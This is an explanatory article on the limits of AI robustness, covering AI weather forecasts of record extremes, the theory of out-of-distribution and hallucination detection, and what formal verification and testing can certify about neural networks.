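However, the models could transfer what they had learned from one ocean to another. Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong storms removed from only one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better on Category 5 storms in the missing region than the models that had seen no strong tropical storms anywhere. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version without that region's strong storms performed about as well as the full model. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, probably because different physical processes drive them. Transfer depended on whether the training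 data contained the same mechanism in any region.

### Did AI models miss record heat?

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A record was any value beyond a location's 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each location and time separately.

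Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate than all of them on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extreme. They also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them would have been poor evidence that a forecast was right.

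In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison treats two kinds of forecast as one. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a record 40°C and a 70% chance of 34°C. The average is 35.8°C, so the AI model never forecasts the record, whereas a single simulation does so 30% of the time.

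This explains why AI models would predict too few records, but it cannot by itself explain their larger errors when a record occurs. On the days that reach 40°C, the average is always 4.2 degrees too low. A single simulation with the same information is right on 30% of those days and 6 degrees too low on the rest, so it is also 4.2 degrees too low on average, but its root mean square error is higher, at 5.0 degrees. So either HRES had another advantage, such as better information or a tendency to forecast warmer extremes, or the AI models do extrapolate badly. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's set of simulations in over 80% of records, which suggests HRES is not a typical simulation.

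Their own comparison avoids the problem by using only probabilistic forecasts. They tested two AI models that produce many possible outcomes, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against IFS, ECMWF's ensemble of 50 simulations, both with and without a simple statistical correction. The table covers heat records on land in 2022. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

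| Forecast | Records hotter than every outcome in the forecast | Reduction in Brier score for records compared with IFS, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The AI models clearly beat the raw ensemble. But the correction, fitted to only two years of forecasts, removed most of the complete misses. Many of those misses therefore came from poor calibration rather than a failure of the physics.

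The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 shows 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis shows 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models did better throughout when checked against the operational analysis, but the ranking varied with ERA5. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, reducing the Brier score for records by 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% three and a half days ahead.

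Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year and do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. A local record is also a mild test of extrapolation, because a temperature unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid. FourCastNet's success across oceans suggests that models can use such similarities. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to face the same limits because those models learn from the same history, and Physics World reports that the team is now testing them.

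### Good tracks, weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that their success depended on which property of the storm was measured. In 2025, FGN (also called WeatherNext2) forecast storm location better than IFS for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. The operational version of GenCast (also called WeatherGen) did so for 78%. But both models underestimated peak winds, while IFS stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

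Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a storm's track depends mainly on large-scale winds that are common in the training data, whereas extreme intensity is rare. Results on unusual tracks fit this explanation. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

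The winds may also be weak simply because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would underestimate them too. Developers had fine-tuned both FGN and GenCast on ECMWF's operational analysis, which shows stronger winds, but the models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's. This part of the problem is more like a missing sensor than a failure of extrapolation.

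### Do larger models lose less accuracy?

A larger model can be more accurate after a shift because it was more accurate before, so researchers measuring robustness have to compare how much accuracy each model loses. In *TokenSwap*, which replaced words with pictures, models trained with more compute lost somewhat less. Results from cell models suggest the opposite, since simple linear methods beat large pretrained models on cell types and species absent from training.

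Both tests used inputs that were unusual but governed by familiar rules. Questions about events after a language model's training cutoff are different, because the answers may not have existed when training ended. Suppose polls before the cutoff give one candidate an 80% chance of winning an election. The best possible forecast has an expected loss of 0.72 bits, and adding parameters cannot lower that without further information. A larger model may get closer to that limit by making better use of the polls. It might also do well on questions about later events that follow from stable trends or published schedules.

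Newer models are often larger and have later training cutoffs, which makes them hard to compare with older models on recent events. A model trained on text that reports an election result will look better at forecasting than one that was not. A fair test of scale would use models with the same cutoff and ask only about events after it.

### How much new data is enough?

Developers can respond to a changed world by letting a model look things up, by putting examples in its input or by training it further. The amount of new data each method needs depends on how much information about the change the model already contains.

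Retrieval, or looking something up, may require only one document. One sentence stating who won the election removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty if the source is right and the model uses it. If programmers rename a function in a software library, a model that already understands what the function does may need only one page of current documentation. Retrieval can't help if nobody has recorded the change. The model may also find outdated documents alongside current ones, and in Xun's small models, misleading old evidence can suppress the use of better evidence.

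A model can also adapt quickly to examples in its input, without changing any parameters, if it already assigns the new relation some probability. Suppose a rash used to indicate disease 1 with 90% reliability, and the model assigns a 1% probability to this relation having reversed. Each confirmed case that fits the reversed rule multiplies the odds of a reversal by nine. After three such cases in a row, the probability of a reversal is about 88%. Lampinen and colleagues' agents adapted to new causal systems after only five steps of experimenting, but they had learned during training how to experiment on systems of that kind.

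Further training is more suitable when the change affects many cases in ways that a few examples can't convey. It usually needs more data, because the model has to learn the new relation and not just recognise it. Ben-David and colleagues analysed how to combine a few labelled examples from the new regime with many from the old one. The learner minimises

α × (error on new examples) + (1 − α) × (error on old examples)

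This weighted error differs from the true error in the new regime by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), apart from the effects of limited samples. If ½d + λ is 0.3, the difference is at most 0.15 when α is 0.5 and at most 0.03 when α is 0.9. But a high α makes the result depend heavily on the few new examples. In experiments on classifying opinions in text, intermediate weights worked better than using only old examples, using only new ones or weighting all examples equally.

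Even checking whether a model still works takes labelled data. If its true error rate after the change is 20%, a sample of 100 confirmed cases will give an estimate within about 8 percentage points of that, 19 times out of 20. Narrowing the margin to 0.8 points takes 10,000 cases. A hospital might collect 100 diagnoses in a week. But if the outcome is survival after three years, the first 100 results will take at least three years, and the treatment may have changed again by then.

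Simulation can replace some of this waiting where people already know the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues suggest training weather models on extreme events generated by physics-based climate models, which can produce plausible heatwaves and storms that have never occurred. The new information then comes from the climate models' equations. No comparable equations exist for how drivers, voters or firms will respond to a forecast, so developers have to learn much of that response by publishing forecasts and observing what people do.

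## Can any detector notice every gap?

Retraining a model after a change only helps if someone notices that it is needed. A detector is any procedure that flags inputs or situations a model does not represent adequately. Detectors can catch many gaps, but none can catch them all, because some gaps do not show up in the data a detector receives. Even when a gap does show up, detecting it reliably requires either labelled examples of errors or assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

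### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a detector at the hospital has to decide from a patient's record whether the patient has a familiar disease or a new one. Let P be the distribution of records for familiar diseases and Q the distribution for the new one. The detector flags some set A of possible records. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the probability that a familiar case produces a record in A, and its miss rate is 1 − Q(A). Together they give

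false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)]

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) for any set A. So whatever the detector flags,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

If the distance is 0.05, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 95%. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% then misses at least 90% of the new cases. Flagging 5% of patients at random would miss 95%, so even the best detector is barely better than chance.

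A detector can combine many traces that are each too weak to reveal a change on their own. Suppose a change raises the share of patients with a rash from 50% to 55%. For a single patient, the distance is only 0.05. But a detector that counts rashes among 1,000 patients and raises the alarm at 525 or more has a false-alarm rate of about 6% and a miss rate of about 5%. The count can show that something has changed, but not which patients are affected.

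If the distance is zero, as it is for the two diseases that look the same in every entry of the record, a detector must respond to both in the same way. Adding patients or using a larger detector does not help. Likewise, in the three worlds with two coins, a detector cannot tell from passive data that a model's answer about an intervention is wrong.

### Can a model learn what is unfamiliar?

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The detector usually learns only from familiar examples, because nobody has collected the unfamiliar ones yet.

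Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. This is because any detector that accepts some inputs would miss all the unfamiliar data if that data consisted only of inputs it accepts.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection.

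Detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair, unless all the available detectors flag the same inputs. The obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose half of the familiar patients and half of the unfamiliar ones have the same ambiguous record, and the other records are distinctive. If 10% of patients are unfamiliar, accepting the ambiguous record leads to errors on 5% of patients and flagging it leads to errors on 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two error rates swap. The familiar examples contain no information about this percentage, so the detector has to make the same choice in both cases.

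Removing the overlap isn't always enough. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For every possible input, at least one available detector flags it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept.
- The available detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way.

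Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. In conventional learning, where the training data contain examples of every class, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning succeeds.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee could require far more examples than anyone can collect. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), notes that a detector also needs a large capacity to succeed across all such cases, so scale can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper also extends the impossibility results to a score that measures only whether a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs as stranger than familiar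 ones.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition. They distinguish cases where a fixed number of examples is enough for a given accuracy from cases where the detector eventually succeeds but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution. Every row in the table assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

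| Further assumption | Does a detector eventually succeed? | Is a fixed number of examples enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not in general | No |
| Unfamiliar inputs are more than a fixed distance away | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| The probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
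| The familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No, even in a region of limited size |

The negative answer in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Many of the positive results use the same cautious rule, which is to accept an input only if the training data rule out that it is unfamiliar. For example, if unfamiliar measurements are always more than 2 units away from familiar ones, and the training data contain measurements of 10 and 13, the detector can safely accept anything from 8 to 15. As more data arrive, the accepted range grows until it covers almost all familiar cases, and the detector never accepts an unfamiliar one.

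Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often have such convenient properties. But the distance between two inputs can depend on the model's representation. If the model represents two diseases identically, a detector that uses only this representation measures zero distance between them, even if the original records differ.

### Detecting hallucinations

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent but false statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether a detector could learn to recognise hallucination from examples of true statements. In their mathematical setting, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector has a list of candidates for K and can check whether a given statement belongs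 to G or to any candidate. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. After each one, it guesses whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the detector could also work out K from true statements alone. Learning theorists have studied that problem since the 1960s, and Dana Angluin established in 1980 when it can be solved. Her condition is that each candidate must contain a finite set of statements that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), that condition fails even for the collection of all regular languages, which are patterns simple enough for a machine with a fixed amount of memory to recognise.

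A small example shows how detection fails. Suppose a model asserts an endless list of statements, numbered from 1. Either all of them are true, or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The detector receives only true statements. It receives statement 1 repeatedly until it reports that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because statement 1 might be the only true one. It then receives statement 2 until it reports hallucination again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so all are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has wrongly reported hallucination infinitely many times.

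Karbasi and colleagues use sets of multiples, such as all even numbers or all multiples of 3, to illustrate the problem. The example is mistaken, because a detector that always picks the multiples of the smallest number in its data so far will eventually pick the right set. The theorem does not depend on this example.

With labelled errors, the detector can succeed for any list of candidates, provided it eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label of "true" or "false". It declares that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model produces. If such a statement exists, the detector will receive it after a finite time.

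This guarantee is limited because the finite time it allows can be extremely long. The detector classifies the model as sound until the first labelled error appears, and there is never a way to tell from its output whether the classification is final. It also classifies the model as a whole and does not flag individual new false statements. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

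The negative result has practical limits too. Ordinary text includes corrections and fact-checks, which are roughly equivalent to labelled errors. Users may also need only an estimate of how often a model is wrong, which experts can provide by checking a random sample of its statements, even though they can't rule out every error.

### How much is still unseen?

A sample can also show roughly how much it has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of items that appear exactly once:

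probability that the next draw is new ≈ items seen once / number of draws

If 80 diagnoses appear exactly once among 1,000 patients, the next patient has about an 80/1,000 = 8% chance of having a diagnosis absent from the sample. This estimate comes from treating each patient in turn as the next one and comparing them with the other 999. In 80 of the 1,000 comparisons, none of the other patients has the same diagnosis.

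The estimate gives the total probability of unseen diagnoses, but not which diagnoses they are or how many there are. The 8% might consist of 80 diseases that each affect 0.1% of patients, or of 8,000 diseases that each affect 0.001%. The estimate is still useful for planning. If the hospital collected 10,000 records and found 300 diagnoses that appeared only once, the estimate would fall to 3%, which would mean that collecting more of the same data was closing gaps in coverage.

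The calculation assumes that the next patient comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose a new virus then accounts for 30% of patients, while the rest have the old mix of diseases. The old sample still gives an estimate of 8%, but the true share of patients with an unseen diagnosis is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 35.6%

No count from the old records can reveal the difference, because the virus had not affected them. The estimate also leaves out gaps caused by a missing sensor, because two diseases that look identical in the records count as one item, however often each occurs. The model may also have failed to learn a disease that does appear in the data.

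### How well do detectors work in practice?

Detectors can work well when an unfamiliar feature is visible in the input. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training data, to locate the anomalies that had caused another model to fail at outlining the liver in scans. Sun and colleagues trained weather models without strong tropical storms, and the models wrongly predicted that such storms would weaken. Checking whether the starting air pressure was lower than any in the training data would have flagged those forecasts, but it would have missed a storm that started weak and later became exceptionally strong.

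Detectors are less reliable when unfamiliar data differs only subtly from familiar data. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* reported in 2018 that existing methods performed close to chance on realistic images. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared popular methods on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others.

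*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why many methods fail. One common type flags an image if the model is unsure how to classify it, and another if the model's internal representation of it is far from those of the training images. Neither directly tests whether the image comes from a different distribution than the training images. For example, a model that classifies cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

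One experiment tested whether a distance-based detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar to a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so its representations of them overlapped. The detector relied on those representations, so it had the same gap.

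They also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on uncertainty also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Detectors did worse on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set the same way, they accepted over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from another, where random guessing would accept 95%. However, SNLI has the same kind of question as the training data, so accepting its examples may not lead to wrong answers.

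Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, identified conditions under which even detectors that learn without class labels are guaranteed to fail.

Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this mainly to errors in the estimated probabilities. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that even accurate probabilities would not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −3 and 3 the same probability, although 3 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by this model's probabilities gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking larger numbers as more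 likely to be unfamiliar gives about 0.92, but it requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

### Does scale improve detection?

Larger models trained on more varied images generally detect unfamiliar images better, because they represent more distinctions. Li, Lu and colleagues measured how much room for improvement remains by training a simple classifier on a model's representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although an ordinary detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from. Across twelve models, the classifier's performance on a difficult test improved very slowly with scale. Even with the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

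The researchers call this error irreducible, but the classifier was linear, and a more powerful one might have found more information in the same representations. The best practical detector did worse than the linear classifier. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers selected only the most useful parts of the representation. But those parts varied from one unfamiliar dataset to another, so nobody could have selected them without knowing in advance which dataset they needed to detect.

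More data of the same kind can make some detectors worse. One type of detector measures uncertainty about a model's parameters, assuming that this uncertainty is greater for unfamiliar inputs. But it shrinks as familiar examples accumulate. In a test with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li, Lu and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

Another approach is to train the detector on examples of unfamiliar data. In one test, researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of images usually improved detection of new classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. This kind of training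 may therefore make a model worse at classifying altered images it could otherwise have recognised.

When a language model says "I don't know", that statement is also the output of a detector. Other methods compare several answers to the same question, because guesses tend to vary more than known facts, but they miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat hallucination detection as a statistical test, much like out-of-distribution detection, and report that their method is robust compared with leading alternatives.

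The studies that Karbasi and colleagues review fit their theory. Language models were significantly worse than people at finding errors in other models' answers, but even a little human feedback greatly improved their performance at this task. A classifier trained on a model's internal states, using sentences labelled correct or incorrect, clearly outperformed methods based on the model's probabilities. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't establish how well the strongest models of 2026 detect gaps in their own knowledge or whether further scaling will improve this.

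### When the evidence doesn't settle the cause

Even after a detector has found a pattern of errors, the cause may be unclear. In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (June 2026), Raynal, Slangen and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding whether the model's representation is at fault. They revised it substantially in September.

In this procedure, the analyst first records the available observations and checks which conclusions they support. If the representation seems inadequate, the analyst lists competing explanations and checks for problems such as faulty measurements or a change in data processing. The last step is a "probe", a new observation or experiment for which the explanations predict different results. If the available evidence fits several explanations, the analyst returns the verdict "NON-DETERMINED" instead of picking one.

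In one thought experiment, a classifier is 95% accurate overall but repeatedly fails on a small subgroup. The subgroup's labels may be unreliable, its data may differ from the training data, a relevant variable may be missing, or the representation may merge cases it should separate. An analyst could verify the labels, measure the missing variable and then test a richer representation. If only the richer representation removes the errors, the original one was probably inadequate. In a second thought experiment, errors increase after someone replaces a sensor. Recalibrating the sensor removes the errors, so the representation did not cause them.

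The verdict "NON-DETERMINED" suits cases like the two hospitals with different death rates, where the records fit both "different patients" and "different care". A detector that had to choose one explanation would be wrong whenever the other was true. The probe is also consistent with the mathematical argument, because a new sensor or an intervention can tell apart explanations that the existing data cannot.

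Raynal and colleagues have not tested the procedure, but they propose a benchmark with six types of case, including some where the representation is adequate and some where the evidence cannot identify the cause. They would compare the procedure with ordinary analysis and standard diagnostic tools, and they accept that it adds little if those tools do equally well. A companion paper, *Bootstrap Theory of Representational Emergence (TBER)*, develops a broader theory of when a new kind of representation becomes necessary. It is also conceptual and includes no algorithm or data.

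The procedure also needs at least one observation that the current representation handles badly. If a hospital has only given a drug to patients who benefit from it, the records may contain no unexplained errors, even if the model would be wrong about everyone else.

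## Can anyone verify that no gap remains?

People can verify some precise properties of particular models, but nobody can verify that a model has no gaps. Verification goes further than running a detector, which may raise no alarm even when a model has gaps. It establishes in advance, with a proof or a statistical guarantee, that a model has a stated property. But a proof covers only the variables in its formal description of the world, and a test supports conclusions only about cases like the ones sampled.

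### Rice's theorem

The best-known limit on verification is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns behavioural properties, such as "gives the correct diagnosis for every record", which depend only on the outputs a program gives for each input. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

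To prove this, suppose that such a procedure, V, exists. Let S be a program that has the property, and assume that a program which never stops running lacks it. Now take any program M and any input i, and build a new program T that does two things:

1. It runs M on i and ignores the result.
2. It then runs S on T's own input and returns the output of S.

If M stops on i, T behaves like S, so T has the property. If M runs forever, T never reaches the second step, so T lacks the property. V's answer about T would therefore show whether M stops on i. Determining this is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for every program and input, so V cannot exist. If a program that never stops does have the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.

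The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It still allows proofs about particular programs, and it allows a procedure that sometimes answers "unknown" but is right whenever it answers "yes" or "no". Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as how many parameters a model has.

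The theorem also doesn't apply to a network of fixed size that runs for a fixed time. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that such a network always stops, so in principle someone could try every input. If a patient's record has 20 yes-or-no entries, there are about a million possible records, and a computer can check them all. With 300 entries there are about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for any computer to ever check.

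Rice's theorem is more relevant to agents that run in an open-ended loop than to a single answer from a model. A language model that writes one token at a time might never stop, but developers can limit how many tokens it writes. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites only one proof that a single transformer with the usual form of attention can simulate any computer. That proof needs numerical precision that grows with the running time, whereas real models use fixed precision.

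### The cost of exact proofs

Exhaustive checking isn't the only way to prove something about a network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network recommends a dose from a blood measurement x:

dose = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3)

The hospital wants a proof that the dose never exceeds 2. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the formula is linear.

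| Blood measurement | First unit | Second unit | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | Off | Off | 0 |
| 1 < x ≤ 3 | On | Off | x − 1, so at most 2 |
| x > 3 | On | On | 2 |

Checking three cases proves the property for infinitely many values of x. But a network with k ReLU units can have up to 2^k combinations of on and off. *Reluplex* (2017) proved several properties of networks intended for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. It also reported that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially longer in the worst case as networks grow.

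Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single layer and a single output. They also showed that the difficulty comes from finding the right combination of ReLU units to be on and off. Given that combination, a computer can quickly check the rest, so verification is fast when the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.

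Practical tools try to avoid checking most of the combinations. For x between 0 and 5, the first unit in the example outputs at most 4 and the second at least 0, so the dose is at most 4, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Splitting the range at x = 3 lowers the bound to 2, because below 3 the first unit outputs at most 2, and above 3 the dose is exactly 2. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines bounds and splits of this kind (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

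A typical task in that competition is to prove that an image classifier gives one particular image the same label after any change up to a set size. Tools earn 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for a wrong one, and each task has a time limit. Even with a correct proof, results very close to the boundary can change with the software. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers.

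Transformers are even harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simplified type in which each position attends to exactly one other. The memory needed to decide whether two of these transformers always give the same output can grow exponentially with the size of their descriptions. The paper says that verification tools have made substantial progress on feed-forward networks but that transformers "remain largely out of reach". These are worst-case results, so a particular transformer might be easier to verify, but scaling makes verification harder because a larger model usually has more cases to rule out.

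### Does undecidability make AI unverifiable?

Several researchers have used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can certify a highly general AI system while never being wrong, always reaching an answer and running in a reasonable time. The argument uses Rice's theorem for systems with unlimited inputs and Trakhtenbrot's theorem for finite machines. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures.

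Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed, finite system, although checking it may take far too long. A hospital that wants to verify one model faces only this case, so it does not need a procedure that works for every possible machine. It can also reject the model if the verifier returns "unknown".

Melo and colleagues propose building systems only from components already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. They also describe a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. For example, a filter that blocks doses above 2 guarantees that no patient gets a recommendation for a higher dose, however large or opaque the model is.

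Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about a system today does not cover what it becomes after it rewrites its own code, and proves that no algorithm can predict for every system whether a safety property will survive the next change. But developers could require a new proof before each new version runs, although this would block some harmless improvements that nobody managed to prove safe. The remaining question is whether a system restricted in this way could still be general enough to be useful, and the undecidability result does not settle it.

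Großmann (2026) is more moderate in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He acknowledges that the complexity results describe worst cases, so some restricted systems may not be hard to verify. But he thinks the results leave little hope for a general procedure that certifies AI systems across open-ended conditions.

The filter's more basic limitation is that it can have the same representational gap as the model. It can block a dose above 2 because "above 2" is easy to define. But to block every drug that doesn't suit the patient's disease, it would need to distinguish the diseases, which it can't do if the hospital never ran the test that separates them.

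### The specification problem

Before anyone can prove that a model is correct, someone has to define "correct" mathematically. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier for pictures of animals. Defining when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. Robustness is easier to define. It means that small changes to a picture don't completely change its label. But a robust model can still have very large gaps, since a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis is perfectly robust.

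Some properties also depend on what happens outside the model, so proving them requires a mathematical description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be that harm never occurs or that its probability stays below a given limit.

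They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence for high-stakes systems, and compare AI to bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but bridges also show how such models fail. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 because its designers had allowed for the wind's steady pressure but not for the twisting motion the wind could set off.

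The same can happen without any error in the proof. The two equally common diseases in the hospital example look identical in its records but need different drugs. The hospital's world model has no variable for the type of disease, so it represents both as one disease that the first drug cures half of the time. A verifier correctly proves that, in this model, giving everyone the first drug will cure about half of the patients. The next year, every patient has the second disease and the drug cures nobody.

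Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this problem in their definition, which requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, if possible, to overestimate the range of what could happen. They also suggest using several world models. In the hospital example, a cautious world model would allow the cure rate to be anything from 0% to 100%. A proof based on it would hold in both years, but it couldn't guarantee that anyone recovers. People have to suspect that the range should be wide in the first place, and they need to know more about the diseases to narrow it.

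Großmann describes a case where the missing fact might not exist yet. An AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, and as far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a very similar interaction, so the same work could help someone cause harm. No world model written before then would have included that pathogen by name.

An adequate world model is also hard to build, even for known effects. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but calls them "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct them when results deviate from the specification. This could make world models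 easier to build and keep them up to date. But a world model learned from passive data would have the same problem with interventions as any other model learned that way.

Guarantees of this kind are most convincing when people already know the relevant variables, as with a dose limit, and weakest for gaps nobody has thought of.

### What can testing certify?

Testing doesn't require a world model, only a sample of cases and a way to recognise failures. Suppose a model makes no errors on 3,000 patients chosen independently and at random. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, that is

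0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

If the true error rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 trials would produce no failures at most about 5% of the time. After such a result, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

| Limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
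|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
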